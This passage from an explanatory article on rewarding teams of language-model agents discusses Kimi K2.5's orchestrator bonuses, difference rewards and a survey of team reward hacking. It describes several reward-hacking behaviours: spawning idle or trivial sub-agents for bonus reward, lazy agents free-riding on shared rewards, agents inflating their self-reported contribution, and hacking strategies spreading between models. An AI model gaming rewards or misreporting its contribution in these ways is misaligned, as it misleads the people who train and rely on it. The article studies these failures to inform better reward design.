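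The shared reward produced most of the gain for three of the four models. Each agent in this setup writes only one message, so every attempt has the same number of turns and the turn-division bias cannot arise. That may be one reason plain shared rewards did reasonably well here.

Difference rewards have the same limit in teams of language models. Li and colleagues found pairings in which the Solver did better alone than with the Thinker. Under difference rewards, a Thinker in such a pairing can avoid negative credit by writing nothing that changes the answer.

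In the same study, agents also graded themselves and each other. The grades determine how the agents split a small bonus after a right answer and a small penalty after a wrong one. An agent that exaggerates its contribution therefore takes more of the penalty when the team is wrong, but it still gains on average if the team is usually right. On MATH500, the graded teams scored between 0 and 1.4 points higher than the shared-reward teams.

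### Kimi's rewards for starting and finishing subtasks

The clearest industrial example of auxiliary rewards for a team comes from Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. As the Kimi Team (2026) explain in *Kimi K2.5*, one agent, the orchestrator, can split a task into subtasks and start sub-agents that work on them at the same time. Moonshot trains the orchestrator by a method it calls Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. The reward is

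r = λ_1 · r_parallel + λ_2 · r_finish + r_perf.

Here r_perf measures success at the task, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, and r_finish rewards it for the share of subtasks the sub-agents complete.

The bonus for starting sub-agents counters what the Kimi Team call serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. An untrained orchestrator divides tasks badly, so delegating looks worse than working alone, and the orchestrator stops delegating before it can get better at it. The handover game has a similar problem, although there the partner is learning too.

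However, the orchestrator can collect this bonus by starting many sub-agents without dividing the task usefully. The Kimi Team call this spurious parallelism and class it as reward hacking. The finishing bonus is meant to prevent it.

This example uses invented figures to show how far it can succeed. Suppose the task is worth 1 point, starting ten sub-agents earns 0.3, and the finishing bonus is 0.2 times the share of subtasks completed. The table gives the average reward for four strategies early in training.

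| What the orchestrator does | Task reward only | With starting bonus | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Delegates real subtasks, and six of ten finish | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Works alone, and starts ten subtasks that never finish | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Works alone, and starts ten trivial subtasks that all finish | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The finishing bonus gives real delegation a higher reward than starting subtasks that never finish. But it also increases the reward for trivial subtasks, because they always finish and the bonus doesn't depend on whether a subtask was useful. *Kimi K2.5* does not discuss this second loophole.

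Moonshot reduces λ_1 and λ_2 to zero over the course of training, a schedule that Kimi's launch announcement calls staged reward shaping. By the end, only the task reward counts, so padding earns nothing. Designers fade out Overcooked's native shaping for the same reason. The bonuses are useful if the orchestrator has learned to delegate well by the time they reach zero. If it has spent training on trivial subtasks, it has had little practice at real delegation and may go back to working alone.

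Training also limits the number of critical steps, which at each stage are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage uses 31 critical steps. Dividing the same work into 18, 17 and 17 steps would reduce that to 19. Extra sub-agents help only if they shorten the longest branch. Many training tasks are too large for one agent to finish within the limit.

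The Kimi Team froze the sub-agents during this training, so only the orchestrator learns. They did this because a right or wrong final answer does not show which sub-agents did well. Freezing also keeps the orchestrator's partners from changing while it learns. This is formally single-agent learning in an environment that contains other agents, so it avoids the credit-assignment problem without solving it.

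The swarm scored higher than a single agent, but the results don't show that the bonuses caused the improvement, because *Kimi K2.5* reports no training run that leaves out the starting bonus, the finishing bonus or the fading. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single agent 60.6%. A single agent that discarded old material when its memory filled up scored 74.9%, which reduces the gap to 3.5 points. On WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, the swarm scored 79.0% and a single agent 72.7%, and the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. Moonshot has kept the method, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm* help page describes a later version that directs up to 300 sub-agents.

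### Other ways to game a team's reward

Chenchen Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, sorts the rewards for teams of language models into eight families. Seven depend, respectively, on the team's outcome, an individual agent's outcome, how well an agent fills its role, intermediate steps, tool use, the verdict of a debate or judge, and how an orchestrator organises the work. The eighth combines several of these, and most of the larger systems in the survey use it.

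The survey also lists five kinds of reward hacking that recur in teams.

| What earns the reward | How agents exploit it | A countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Working in parallel | Start sub-agents that do nothing useful | Reward finished subtasks, count critical steps |
| The team's outcome | Contribute little and share the reward | Estimate each agent's contribution |
| Messages that a judge scores | Write longer messages | Reward the resolution of the debate |
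| Successful tool calls | Make many redundant calls | Make the reward depend on the task's outcome |
| Approval by a similar model | Drift together with the judge | Train the judge on formal checks |

Redundant tool calls are the same kind of failure as the onion loop in Overcooked. Approval by a similar model has no counterpart in that game, because the simulator counts the soups. Such approval matters for tasks like writing reports, which have no answer that a program can check.

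In a survey, Chenchen Zhang found no system that adjusts the weights between rewards automatically and no theory of how fast to fade them, and designers set them by hand. The survey describes Kimi's r_parallel as a reward for genuine speedup, but Moonshot labels it a reward for starting sub-agents in its own formula. This matters because an orchestrator can earn a reward for starting sub-agents even if they sit idle, which wouldn't earn it a reward for genuine speedup.

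*Avalon-M1*, from November 2026, trains every agent on one collective advantage, with no credit for individuals. The paper also describes DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which adds a collaboration bonus and a delay penalty to the team's outcome reward. The delay penalty favours short exchanges, as ReMA's division by turns can, but it does so through the reward. It could encourage the same laziness if the agents answer faster when one of them says little.

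### Which lessons carry over from the kitchens?

Lazy agents and padded subtasks appear in both settings, so the warnings about shared rewards and repeatable bonuses also apply to teams of language models. But laziness does not always do these teams much harm. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make soup alone, but a single model can often solve a maths problem without help, so a planner that does all the work may be efficient. A low influence score for one agent is therefore not enough to show a failure, and the team should have to beat one trained model that uses the same total computation.

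Exploits can also spread more easily, because language models read each other's work. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, small open models led stronger commercial models to hack their rewards. Hacking also spread between roles, since agents trained as coders wrote plans for hacking that coders that had not learned to hack then carried out. Some orchestrators favoured the hacking agents without hacking themselves. Freezing the sub-agents' weights would not prevent this kind of spread.

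Potential-based shaping remains untested in these teams. Moonshot instead gradually reduces its bonuses to zero, which removes the incentive at the end of training but gives no guarantee about what the orchestrator learns before then. A potential function would need to score unfinished conversations, for example by estimating the chance that each leads to a right answer.

People also wrote the reward terms in all of these studies, so none has a direct counterpart to the searches in Overcooked, where reward programs written by a language model improved returns. Such a search for a team of language models would take far more compute, because each candidate program would require training large models instead of two small networks.

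Tests with unfamiliar partners are also missing. Li and colleagues combined two different models in one team, but trained them together. A planner trained alongside a reasoner that gives blank replies might ignore a new reasoner that works properly.
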